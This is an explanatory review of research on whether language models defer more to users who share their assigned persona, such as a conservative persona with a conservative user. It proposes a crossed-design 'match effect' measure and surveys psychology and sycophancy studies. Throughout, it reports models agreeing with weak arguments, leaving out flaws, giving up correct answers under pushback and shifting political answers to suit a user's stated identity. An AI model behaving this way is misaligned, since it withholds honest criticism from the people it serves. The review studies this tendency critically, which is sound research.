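# Do language models defer more to users who seem to share their assigned identity?

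## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often agree with users more than the evidence warrants, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Many chatbots also play a character assigned by the company that deploys them, such as a conservative commentator, a nurse or a fan of a particular football club. Users reveal identities of their own, on purpose or in passing. When the two identities match, the model might defer to the user more than it otherwise would, much as people tend to favour members of their own group.

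In an invented case, a developer tells a model that it is a conservative. A user who says they are also a conservative asks for an honest review of a short argument that a later start raised exam results at a local high school, because results rose the term after the school moved its first lesson an hour later. The argument is weak because it rests on one school and one term, and the user never checked whether results also rose at schools that kept the old timetable. The model calls the argument persuasive and suggests a livelier opening line. In a new conversation under the same instruction, a user who says they are a liberal pastes in the same argument word for word, and the model points out that one term at one school cannot show what caused the rise.

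Two conversations cannot establish that the model favoured a user for seeming to share its assigned identity. The difference could be chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Even if it held up over a thousand runs, the model might be gentler with conservative users whatever identity the developer gave it.

### How the model and the user get their identities

A developer usually assigns a model an identity through the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user normally does not see. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, on the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes how every instruction has an authority level, with the higher level prevailing in a conflict. Developers can give instructions within OpenAI's limits, and users can give them within the limits the developer sets. A system prompt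 line such as "You are a conservative" therefore affects the whole conversation. It gives the model an assigned identity, or persona, which can be political, demographic or based on temperament. The identity can also be membership of what psychologists would call a minimal group, an arbitrary label such as "Group Blue" with no history or content.

A persona can change how much a model defers even when the user has revealed nothing about their identity. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 small open-weight models and found that personality affected sycophancy in many of them. Baseline rates ranged from 0.12 to 1.00 across models. A rate measured under a persona therefore means little unless it is compared with an identity-neutral baseline, which uses the same task but gives no identity to the model or the user.

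A model can receive information about a user's identity in several ways. The simplest is for the user to state it, as in "I'm a conservative." A developer can also supply a profile. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, added a "user context" block to the system prompt that described the user as, for instance, one of the Faith and Flag Conservatives, a group in the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. Chatbots with a memory feature build such profiles by condensing earlier conversations into a few key details.

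When nobody states an identity, the model may infer one from what the user asks about and how they write. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American college students, about 90 queries each, and had two models guess each student's politics from the record. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. A null result in a test that relies on inferred identity may therefore mean only that the model misread the user and had no match to respond to.

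Identity also has to be separated from opinion. Someone who says "I'm a conservative and this tax is too high" states both a group and a view, and a model that agrees about the tax may be responding to either. Fu and colleagues separated the two by showing models the same news event with an identity label alone, an opinion without identity markers, both, or neither. They scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) and subtracted the score for the version with no user information to get the stance shift. The event was the same in every version, so differences in the facts can't explain the shift.

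### Agreement, candour and holding a position

Deference means agreeing with someone, giving way to them or withholding criticism more than the evidence warrants. A model can show one of these behaviours without the others.

Agreement is the easiest to count, because the user asserts something and the model either endorses it or doesn't. But endorsing a true claim is simply correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on before grading the reply. Their grader, itself a language model, placed replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and flagged only those that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. It matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 test items. Without some check on whether claims are valid, a persona that happens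 to receive more true claims from users who share its identity will look deferential to them.

Candour concerns what the model volunteers. In the school example, the model told the conservative nothing false but left out the flaw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give omission its own place on their scale, closer to agreement than a neutral reply. Researchers can also measure candour in personal advice. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work by Cheng and others that used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 42% of cases, models affirmed conduct that the forum's human readers had judged inappropriate.

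Whether a model holds its position can be tested only after it has taken one and the user has objected. A common test is to ask only "Are you sure?" *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of failing. A model can drop its correction of a verifiably false claim, or it can abandon a neutral position and adopt the user's opinion. The objection must contain no new argument, because changing an answer in response to a better reason is not a failure.

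Some measures roll these behaviours together. Anthropic's classifier, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, looked at whether Claude pushed back, maintained its positions, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A composite like this is reasonable for tracking a product. For the present question it could hide the answer, because a model might agree with in-group and out-group users equally often and still criticise its in-group less. (The in-group is whoever shares the model's assigned identity; the out-group is whoever belongs to the contrasting one.)

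*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) provides direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. It compared stated wrong opinions with content-free pushback on the same multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B yielded least often to pushback, at 10.7% and 0.8%. Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pushback 38.6% of the time, slightly more than the 32.8% for a single stated opinion. All three models are small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. But testing only pushback would have made Gemma look almost immune, so a finding of no match effect on one outcome should not be assumed to hold for the others.

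### Deference and ordinary adaptation

A good adviser speaks differently to different people. If the model explains the flaw in the school argument to one user with an example from business and to another with an example from a trade union, it has adapted to each user, and both still learn that the argument fails.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gave some cue, the model shifted towards that cue, and the shift made the reply epistemically worse, for example by dropping a needed caveat or accepting a premise without scrutiny. Friendliness or a change of style does not count as a shift. The rule has been tried only in a 48-item annotation pilot, but it suits this question well, since a user's stated group is a cue and a grader can look for ways the shift made the reply worse.

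Framing is harder to classify. A model can describe a news story through a conservative lens for a conservative reader without endorsing anything. Jain and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy when it becomes excessive, and concede that "excessive" is a normative judgment. OpenAI took a position on it in the October revision of its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses they want to hear it. The revision does allow models to use what they know about a user, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads it as asking them to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it.

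A developer who assigns a model a conservative identity has asked for a conservative perspective, so a conservative slant in its answers is intended, but nobody has asked for the standard of criticism to depend on who the user is. Role-play may well explain some of this behaviour, since a convincing conservative character would arguably be softer on fellow conservatives. Even so, a user with a weak argument doesn't get the criticism they asked for.

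### Users and peers

Much of the research on group identity in language models places a model among other participants, often other AI agents, rather than with users. The model sees the others' answers and then gives its own, and it conforms if it adopts their answer against its own first judgment. The design goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose subjects in 1951 went along with a unanimous and wrong group 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that could solve the tasks fairly reliably conformed 10.4% of the time. Models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for models generally.

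That last pattern suggests that conformity should be distinguished from sycophancy, partly because another participant's answer is evidence. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between normative influence, where people yield to avoid conflict, and informational influence, where they yield because they are unsure and assume the other party knows better. Users can also exert both kinds, especially when they seem expert. A model that follows in-group peers may therefore be treating them as better informed, which would predict little about whether it withholds criticism from an in-group user when it can answer the question well itself.

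Another reason is that developers tune models on human judgments of which reply is better, and those judgments come from people in the position of users. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that the resulting deference may spread to other socially framed information, but it still treats conformity to a group as distinct from sycophancy. It is not clear that the two increase together. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one study in which agreement with users increased with model size and another in which larger models were more independent of their peers. The tasks differed, so these findings don't establish that size has opposite effects on the two, but they are reason enough to treat peer experiments as indirect evidence about users.

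### The match effect

To isolate the effect of a shared identity, a researcher needs two personas and two kinds of user. Call the personas A and B, say conservative and liberal, and the corresponding users a and b. An experiment that runs every persona with every user has a crossed design, and here it produces four rates of deference. Write D(A,b) for the rate at which persona A defers to user b, and likewise for the rest. The match effect is

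M = [D(A,a) + D(B,b) − D(A,b) − D(B,a)] / 2

The two rates with a plus sign come from conversations where model and user share an identity, and the two with a minus sign come from conversations where they do not. Each persona and each user appears once with each sign, so M is unaffected if persona A is simply more agreeable than B, or if models are gentler with user a whatever persona they play. M measures only the extra deference that comes from the pairing. A positive M means that the model defers more to its in-group, and a negative M means that it defers less.

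Two invented sets of results show what the formula does.

| | D(A,a) | D(B,b) | D(A,b) | D(B,a) | Gap for persona A alone | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60% | 56% | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 8 points |
| Case 2 | 60% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 10 points | 0 |

In case 1, persona A defers to its own group 10 points more often than to the other, and persona B does the same by 6 points. M is the average of those gaps. In case 2, persona A still defers 10 points more to its own group, but persona B defers 10 points less to its own group than to the other. Both personas therefore defer 10 points more to user a. Persona A is also 5 points more deferential than B to everyone. These two differences explain all four numbers, with no added effect from sharing an identity. A researcher who tested only persona A would see identical results in the two cases and report a 10-point in-group bias in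 each.

Published work rarely reports a quantity in this form. The closest measure in Fu and colleagues' study is the interaction term in an analysis of variance, which measures how far the combined influence of persona and user departs from the sum of their separate influences. The study reports this term as a share of variance, which has no sign, so a large value could mean either more or less deference in matched pairs. The scores also measure political stance rather than deference itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "matched" differently, for a profile that fits the user who is asking, in experiments where the model has no assigned identity.

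M measures deference to a shared identity only if both users present the same material. If each user brought an argument typical of their own side, the conservative persona would agree with the conservative user because the developer asked it to hold conservative views, and the liberal persona would agree with the liberal user for the same kind of reason. M would then be large even if neither persona responded to who was speaking. This is why the argument about school hours was the same in both conversations and had no obvious political side.

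M also doesn't show whether the model is deferring more to its in-group or less to its out-group. Telling these apart requires an identity-neutral baseline. If the model in case 1 defers 50% of the time when nobody has an identity, the personas have increased deference to the in-group and left deference to the out-group unchanged. If the baseline is 60%, no pairing produces more deference than the baseline, and the 8 points come mostly from reduced deference to the out-group.

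## What social psychology predicts, and why a model might behave the same way

Research on people is the main reason to expect a model with a conservative persona to go easier on a conservative user. Much of that research finds that people favour and follow their own group, but some suggests that they also criticise it more freely. A language model belongs to a group only because someone assigned it that identity, so predicting its behaviour also requires explaining how a human pattern would get into its replies.

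### Favouring a group that means nothing

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys favoured their own group even though they couldn't give any money to themselves.

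Participants favored their own group even when this meant it received less. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a teaching text on these experiments, explains that some choices required a trade-off between how much a participant's own group received and how far it came out ahead of the other group. In a simplified version, a boy can give 15 points to a member of each group, or 12 to a member of his own group and 7 to a member of the other. The second option gives both recipients fewer points, and its only advantage is that his own group gets more than the other.

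Tajfel and John Turner explained such choices with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and like those groups to compare well with others. Spears (2021), in the review *Social Influence and Group Identity*, adds that the minimal-group studies suggest that categorisation, rather than similarity, causes the favouritism. If the same held for models, the shared label "Group Blue" could be enough to produce a match effect, and a user who only resembled the persona in taste or manner would benefit less.

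But a boy could give a fellow group member money without believing what he said. Group pride is also a weak basis for predicting a language model's behaviour, unless the model reproduces the behaviour of people who feel that pride.

### Treating the in-group as informed

Turner's later self-categorization theory bears more directly on deference. It holds that people can think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group, and that when they think of themselves as members, they expect other members to see the world as they do. They therefore take another member's agreement as evidence that they are right, and disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves. Turner applied this to Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines. As Spears explains, other people's wrong answers could unsettle participants because they assumed that anyone with normal eyesight would see what they saw.

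The group membership that matters depends on the topic. In one experiment that Spears describes, each discussion group had a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. The claim that British food is bad divided them by nationality, and the claim that television should show more sport divided them by sex. The theory therefore predicts that a model with a conservative persona will show a larger match effect on an argument about tax than on the argument about school hours.

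Who counts as in-group also depends on the comparison that the conversation suggests. Moderate feminists moved towards the views of radical feminists when researchers presented the radicals as part of the same movement, but not when they presented them as a separate group. Similarly, a libertarian user might count as in-group for a conservative persona in a conversation about socialism, but as out-group in one about drug laws.

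Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, tested the theory with Asch's task. Fifty students on an introductory psychology course judged which of three lines matched another line. Each sat with three confederates, people secretly working with the experimenters, who introduced them either as psychology students or as ancient history students from the same university. On nine of the 18 trials the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Some participants then answered aloud, while others wrote their answers down privately. InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching site's account of the experiment, gives the average number of wrong answers, out of nine, on which participants went along with the confederates:

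| | In-group confederates (psychology) | Out-group confederates (ancient history) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered aloud | 5.23 (58%) | 0.75 (8%) |
| Answered privately | 3.00 (33%) | 2.33 (26%) |

Later authors often quote the 58% and 8% beside a third figure, 32%. This is the average over all four conditions (138 of 432 answers), and every condition involved group identity. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, which adapts the design to language models, nevertheless calls it an identity-neutral baseline. The figure also equals the rate Asch reported in 1951, but that is a rough comparison at best because Asch tested different people decades earlier. Without a neutral condition, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from following the in-group more and how much from following the out-group less.

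The two private figures did not differ significantly, so group membership mainly affected what people would say in front of others. Abrams and colleagues conclude that an audience creates pressure to conform only when it is the in-group. With an out-group, participants conformed less when they answered aloud than when they answered in private.

That fits poorly with the idea that people follow their in-group because it seems better informed, since good information should count in private too. The pattern looks mostly like what psychologists call compliance, which is agreeing only in public, rather than acceptance, which is coming to believe what the group says. However, participants also reported more uncertainty when in-group confederates contradicted them. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, also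 relay a concern that someone who writes their answers while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider, which could have lowered conformity in the private condition.

A chatbot's reply to a user is like an answer given aloud. If the parallel holds, a chatbot assigned a conservative persona might praise a conservative user's argument in conversation but grade it accurately in a report the user will never see.

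Other experiments suggest a smaller effect than the gap between 58% and 8%. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's lines, 12 of them with an out-group majority. Among the 97 American experiments, conformity to out-groups was lower by about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with an average conformity effect of 0.92 standard deviations. In the full international set, neither this difference nor the difference between public and private answers was statistically significant. Bond and Smith also note that participants in a typical Asch experiment probably saw the confederates as fellow students. If so, the usual results already describe conformity to an in-group.

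*Peer influence*, a 2013 experiment with 24 participants, found that people's judgments on a task with dots matched an in-group member's estimate on 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's on 65.4%, a gap of only 2.4 percentage points. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication of Asch's experiment in which 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina also conformed more to an in-group majority. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is not, and a match effect of two or three points in a model would be easy to miss.

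### Party labels and unrelated expertise

The effect of group labels can be much larger where the right answer is open to dispute. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare. They read about a policy that was either more generous than any existing American programme or harsher than any. The same report put support at 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), the students gave these average ratings:

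| | Democrats support the policy | Republicans support the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 2.69 | 5.49 |

This is a crossed design, so the formula for M applies, with support for the policy in place of deference. M is (5.46 + 5.49 − 3.15 − 2.69) / 2, or about 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. The policy's content, by contrast, did not divide liberals from conservatives once they knew which party supported it.

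The policy's content did matter when Cohen removed the party information. In a follow-up experiment, liberal students without that information preferred the generous policy, rating it 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. When students were told that Democrats backed the harsh policy and Republicans the generous one, they rated the harsh policy 5.00 and the generous one 3.20.

Careless reading does not seem to explain this. In a further experiment, conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who did not, and recalled about as many details. Cohen proposes that a group's endorsement changes what people think the policy is, including the facts they assume about it and the values they think it serves. A model that behaved similarly might read an in-group user's vague argument charitably, perhaps assuming that the user had compared other schools. It would then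 be deferring to the user without saying anything false about the argument's logic.

People were also poor at identifying what had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the influence of the proposal's details on their view at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at only 3.25. If models resemble people in this way, asking a model whether the user's politics affected its review would reveal little.

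People may rely less on a label when they have better information. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments in which American adults relied less on party cues when given factual details about a policy. Conditions that demanded more mental effort made no measurable difference. In the original experiments, by contrast, participants had plenty of detail and still followed their party. The effect of information in the later experiments also varied by issue. For models, it is reasonable to expect a smaller match effect when an argument's flaw is obvious than when the argument leaves more to interpretation.

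Self-categorization theory suggests that party labels should matter on welfare and fade on a topic with no political side, but Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found in *Epistemic spillovers* that political similarity can matter even on a non-political task. Participants learned about other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted geometric shapes. They judged the politically like-minded to be better at sorting shapes, turned to them for advice even when others were more accurate, and were more influenced by them. This is a reason to look for a match effect even on the argument about school hours. However, participants learned opinions and not just group labels, so the result may reflect shared views more than shared identity.

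### When sharing a group brings more criticism

Research on criticism gives less reason than research on agreement to expect leniency towards the in-group. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey found that people take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider, which is called the intergroup sensitivity effect. For instance, Australians who read unflattering remarks about Australians reacted less defensively when the author was also Australian. They tended to assume that an insider meant the criticism constructively.

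The prediction for a model depends on who is criticising whom. When the model reviews a user's work, sharing the user's group would give it more licence to be blunt, so it should be more candid. When a user objects to the model's answer, the model should accept the objection more readily if the user belongs to its in-group, and it might abandon its position sooner. However, Hornsey studied criticism of whole groups, and criticism of one person's argument may work differently.

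José Marques and colleagues found a related pattern called the black sheep effect. In a 1988 paper, Belgian students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but rated unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. The usual explanation is that a bad member threatens the group's reputation, so other members want to distance themselves from that person. On this account, a conservative persona might be especially hard on a conservative user who defends a conservative tax policy with invented figures. It would have less reason to be hard on the school argument, which doesn't reflect on anyone's politics.

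The black sheep effect also means that people judge in-group members more extremely in both directions. If a model praised good in-group work too warmly and criticized bad in-group work too harshly, an average over good and bad essays could show no match effect. The same persona could also agree more with in-group users' opinions while finding more faults in their writing.

### Four routes into a model's replies

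A model could reproduce any of these patterns without sharing the human motives behind them. It could imitate the text it learned from, play its assigned character faithfully, follow habits from training on human approval, or guess what the user wants. These explanations predict different behavior when the persona and user don't match, such as when a conservative persona reads the school argument for a liberal user.

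**Imitation** starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of mostly human writing. In that writing, conservatives often side with conservatives and argue with liberals. Assigning the model a conservative identity makes it more likely to write this way, and a user who says "I'm a liberal" makes an argumentative reply more likely still. The model should therefore give the mismatched user a cooler, more critical review than the matched user, and probably a more critical one than if neither the model nor the user had an identity.

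If the model is imitating human writing, the size of the effect should depend on how the two groups write to and about each other. It should be large for rival parties or football clubs and small for nurses and teachers. Hardly anyone writes as a member of an arbitrary group such as Group Blue, except in accounts of experiments like Tajfel's. A match effect with such labels would suggest that the model had learned a general habit of siding with its own group, or that it was reproducing the result described in those accounts. Human writing also contains bitter quarrels within movements, so a model that imitates it could show the black sheep effect.

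The effect of **role-play** depends on the character the developer describes. A loyal party activist would be lenient with fellow conservatives and look for flaws in a liberal's argument. A conservative editor known for treating every author alike would give both users the same review, so M would be close to zero. If the developer writes only "You are a conservative", the model has to fill in the rest of the character and may use a stereotype.

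The model's idea of a conservative also comes from human text, so role-play and imitation are hard to separate when the instruction is brief. They are easier to separate if the developer adds that the character never favours its own side. A model playing the part faithfully should then stop favouring conservative users, so any remaining favouritism would suggest imitation.

**Training on approval** gives a different prediction, because developers tune models on the judgments of people who may prefer replies that agree with them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested that preference with 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 instructed to argue for or against it and to be either extroverted or introverted.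 The experimenters had measured participants' opinions and extroversion beforehand, so they could compare the effects of sharing an opinion with those of sharing a personality trait.

Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in opinion alignment was associated with an increase of about 0.22 standard deviations in trust and 0.16 in satisfaction. Sharing a personality brought no such benefit. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted model about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Participants also changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed with them, even though they found it less persuasive.

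Eder and colleagues measured people's ratings and did not train a model on them, but the ratings show which behaviour such training could reward. Users gave higher ratings when the assistant agreed with their opinion, and showed no sign of wanting an assistant of their own kind. Extroversion is a poor stand-in for a political or ethnic group, though, so users could still prefer an assistant that shares one of those. On this evidence, the approval route predicts that the liberal user will get the same soft review as the conservative, whatever identity the developer assigned. Deference would be high in every pairing, and M would be near zero. *LLMs Trust Their Own* raises a similar possibility, that training models to defer to people may override a tendency to discount out-groups.

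Approval could still produce a match effect indirectly. If users forgive criticism more easily when the assistant shares their group, as Hornsey's work might suggest, a frank reply would lose less approval from an in-group user than from an out-group user. Training would then teach the model to be more candid in matched pairs, making M negative for withheld criticism. This could happen only if raters had seen the model in a variety of personas.

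A model may decide how much to challenge users by guessing what they want, which can look like good service. A conservative who seeks out a conservative assistant and mentions their politics may want an ally, while a liberal who does the same may want to hear how the other side would attack an argument. A model that reasoned this way would challenge the mismatched user more. But it could also guess that the liberal was wary of a hostile reception and soften its criticism, so the match effect could go in either direction.

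The effect should shrink when the model has less to guess about what users want. If both users say they are about to submit the argument to a demanding examiner and need every flaw listed, the model can't learn much more from their politics about the kind of help they want. The effect should also shrink if the model knows that the company assigned users to assistants at random, because it then can't infer anything about a liberal user's wishes from their being in the conversation. Favouritism that remained after both changes would need another explanation.

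More than one route may operate in the same model, and one can hide another's effect. If approval training has made a model endorse nearly every argument it receives, imitation or role-play can't make it endorse in-group arguments much more often. Any match effect would have to appear as lower deference towards the out-group, or on a measure that still has room to vary, such as the number of flaws the model mentions.

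## Experiments that vary only the model's identity or only the user's

Most experiments on identity and deference give an identity to the model or to the user, but not to both. They cannot show a match effect, because M compares two personas across two kinds of user. They do measure the two effects that are easiest to mistake for a match effect when a researcher runs only half of a crossed design. A persona can make a model more deferential towards everybody, and some users can get more deference than others whatever the model's persona.

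### Warm words about "us"

A model can favour "us" over "them" without being told who "us" is. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had each of 56 models complete 2,000 sentences that began "We are" or "They are", then used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are".

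Human writing has the same bias: the corresponding figures were 68% and 69% in four collections of web text that developers commonly use for training. Hu and colleagues then further trained several small models on tweets by American partisans, which raised the figures from 86% and 82% to 361% and 550%. When they removed the positive in-group sentences and the negative out-group sentences from the tweets before training GPT-2, its bias returned to roughly its original level or lower. This is good evidence for part of the imitation route, because it shows that models learn us-and-them language from their training text.

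The experiment doesn't show how a model treats a user, because no model in it had an assigned identity and nobody was asking for a review or an opinion. Companies and clubs also use "We are" to describe themselves, so some of the warmth may have little to do with rivalry. A conservative persona that speaks fondly of conservatives may therefore be reproducing a habit of language, and could still criticize a conservative's bad argument. The bias was also weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind people chat with, although Hu and colleagues found it in real chatbot conversations too.

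*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced the "we" and "they" tendencies to specific connections inside two versions of GPT-2 and two Llama models. The two sets of connections overlapped only partly, and they reorganised after further training. If chat models are built similarly, leniency towards an in-group and harshness towards an out-group could change separately, and a result from one version of a model might not hold for the next.

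*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a shared identity. It gave a model a persona and a short story about someone's experience, then asked how strongly that person felt an emotion. A model with a white persona predicted more sadness for a white person than for a Black person in an identical situation. The pairing of identities matters here, but the other person is a character in a story, so the model can't agree with them or soften a criticism to spare their feelings.

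### Political personas with no user to please

Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, gave GPT-4o a Republican identity, a Democratic identity or none. The model then rated its agreement with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, 100 times each, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| | No identity | Republican persona | Democratic persona |
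|---|---|---|---|
| Republican statements | −1.53 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic statements | 2.43 | −0.54 | 2.84 |

Dong and colleagues call the changes from the no-identity column ingroup and outgroup bias. The Republican persona raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. The Democratic persona raised agreement with Democratic statements by 0.41 points and lowered agreement with Republican ones by 1.02.

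The experiment had no users, so it did not measure a match effect. Putting its ratings into the formula for M, with the statements in place of users, still gives about 3.4 points on a scale that spans six, which would be a very large match effect. The Republican persona agreed with Republican statements because the instruction told the model to be a Republican. A test for the match effect therefore has to give both users the same material.

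The instruction told the model both that it was a Republican and that it believed in fewer government services and a free market. The Democrat version paired the label with an equivalent belief. When Dong and colleagues used the label alone or the belief alone, the changes were in the same direction but much smaller. A developer who writes only "You are a conservative" can therefore expect a weaker persona than the table suggests.

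The two personas also differed in how strongly they agreed with their own side's statements. The Democratic persona's agreement was near the top of the scale, while the Republican persona's was only mild. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the Democratic statements, which explains the difference more simply than greater group loyalty in Democratic personas would. A researcher who tested each persona only with its own side's arguments might attribute the difference to loyalty.

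### Agreeable characters and models trained on a group's opinions

Personas can also change how much a model agrees with people, as well as what it believes. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* tested this with 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character answered the same 4,950 prompts, in which a user gave an opinion and asked something like "Don't you agree?" The users' group identities did not vary.

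In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The link was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87. A rough calculation from the published effect size suggests that the more agreeable half of the characters agreed about 8 percentage points more often than the less agreeable half. This gap, which came from temperament alone, is as large as the match effect in case 1 of the invented example. If a model stereotypes one group as friendlier than another, assigning those groups as personas could produce a gap this large without any in-group effect.

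In the same nine models, however, assigning a character usually reduced agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.36 as a generic assistant and averaged 0.05 across the characters. If a conservative persona agrees with liberal users less than the generic assistant does, that isn't enough to show hostility towards an out-group, because almost any persona would lower agreement. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the more agreeable characters agreed with users slightly less. Much of the scoring relied on keyword matching, so the figures are better for ranking characters than for measuring how sycophantic any of them was.

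A developer can also build a group's views into the model through training. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small models to match the opinions of 13 American demographic groups in Pew surveys. In their most effective method, the model learned from pairs of replies to prefer the one that took the group's most common position. They then measured sycophancy with no persona in the prompt and no sign of who the user was. To test sycophancy in personal advice, they used posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and left out posts that revealed the author's politics, sex, education, income or marital status.

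After training on Democrats' opinions, three of the four models affirmed these authors more warmly than before, and after training on Republicans' opinions, all four affirmed them less warmly. The models trained on Democrats' opinions were also less likely to abandon correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Because the same training made the models warmer on one measure and firmer on another, about half or more of the change cancelled out when Zhao and colleagues averaged all seven of their measures.

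Since the models had no information about which group a user belonged to, none of this can be a match effect, but it could easily be mistaken for one. A researcher who gave both versions only Democratic users would find the Democratic version warmer, and might conclude that it favoured users who shared its identity.

Even the extra warmth may reflect the opinions a model was trained on rather than deference. A model trained on a group's opinions about family duties will judge a family quarrel differently, whoever describes it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the Democratic version judged authors more critically while affirming them more warmly. They also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could come from random variation in training.

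### Users who reveal their politics

Experiments on the user's side began with sycophancy itself. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models tended to align their answers with views the user had expressed. A user can also imply those views through a biography. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether such a biography would change what GPT-3.5 refused to do. Simulated users introduced themselves and then made a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as asking for an argument for a controversial policy. GPT-3.5 refused at these rates:

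| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning request | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal-leaning request | 68% | 40% |

Averaged over the two kinds of request, GPT-3.5 refused conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%. Its refusals depended on whether the request matched the user's politics. The model had no political persona, but if a researcher had given it a conservative one and tested only conservative requests, they could have found the same 32-point gap between users and wrongly attributed it to the persona.

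The model also seemed to infer users' politics from other details. It treated fans of an American football team as more conservative when the team's real fans were more conservative, with a correlation of 0.42. But ChatGPT wrote the user biographies, only five for each group, and Li and colleagues warn that the biographies reflect ChatGPT's stereotypes rather than real people. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a warning about experimental design.

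Newer models also respond to a one-line introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the user wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," that share fell to 14–43%. It rose to 85–93% when users introduced themselves as progressive Democrats. An introduction from a university researcher changed the share by no more than five points, so the models were reacting to the user's stated politics and not just to being given an introduction.

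The models may have interpreted the introduction as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains only part of the shift. When they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time even with no introduction, which suggests they form expectations about users without any instruction. But a model that can guess what a user wants when asked may not use that guess when it answers normally.

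### An audit in ordinary conversation

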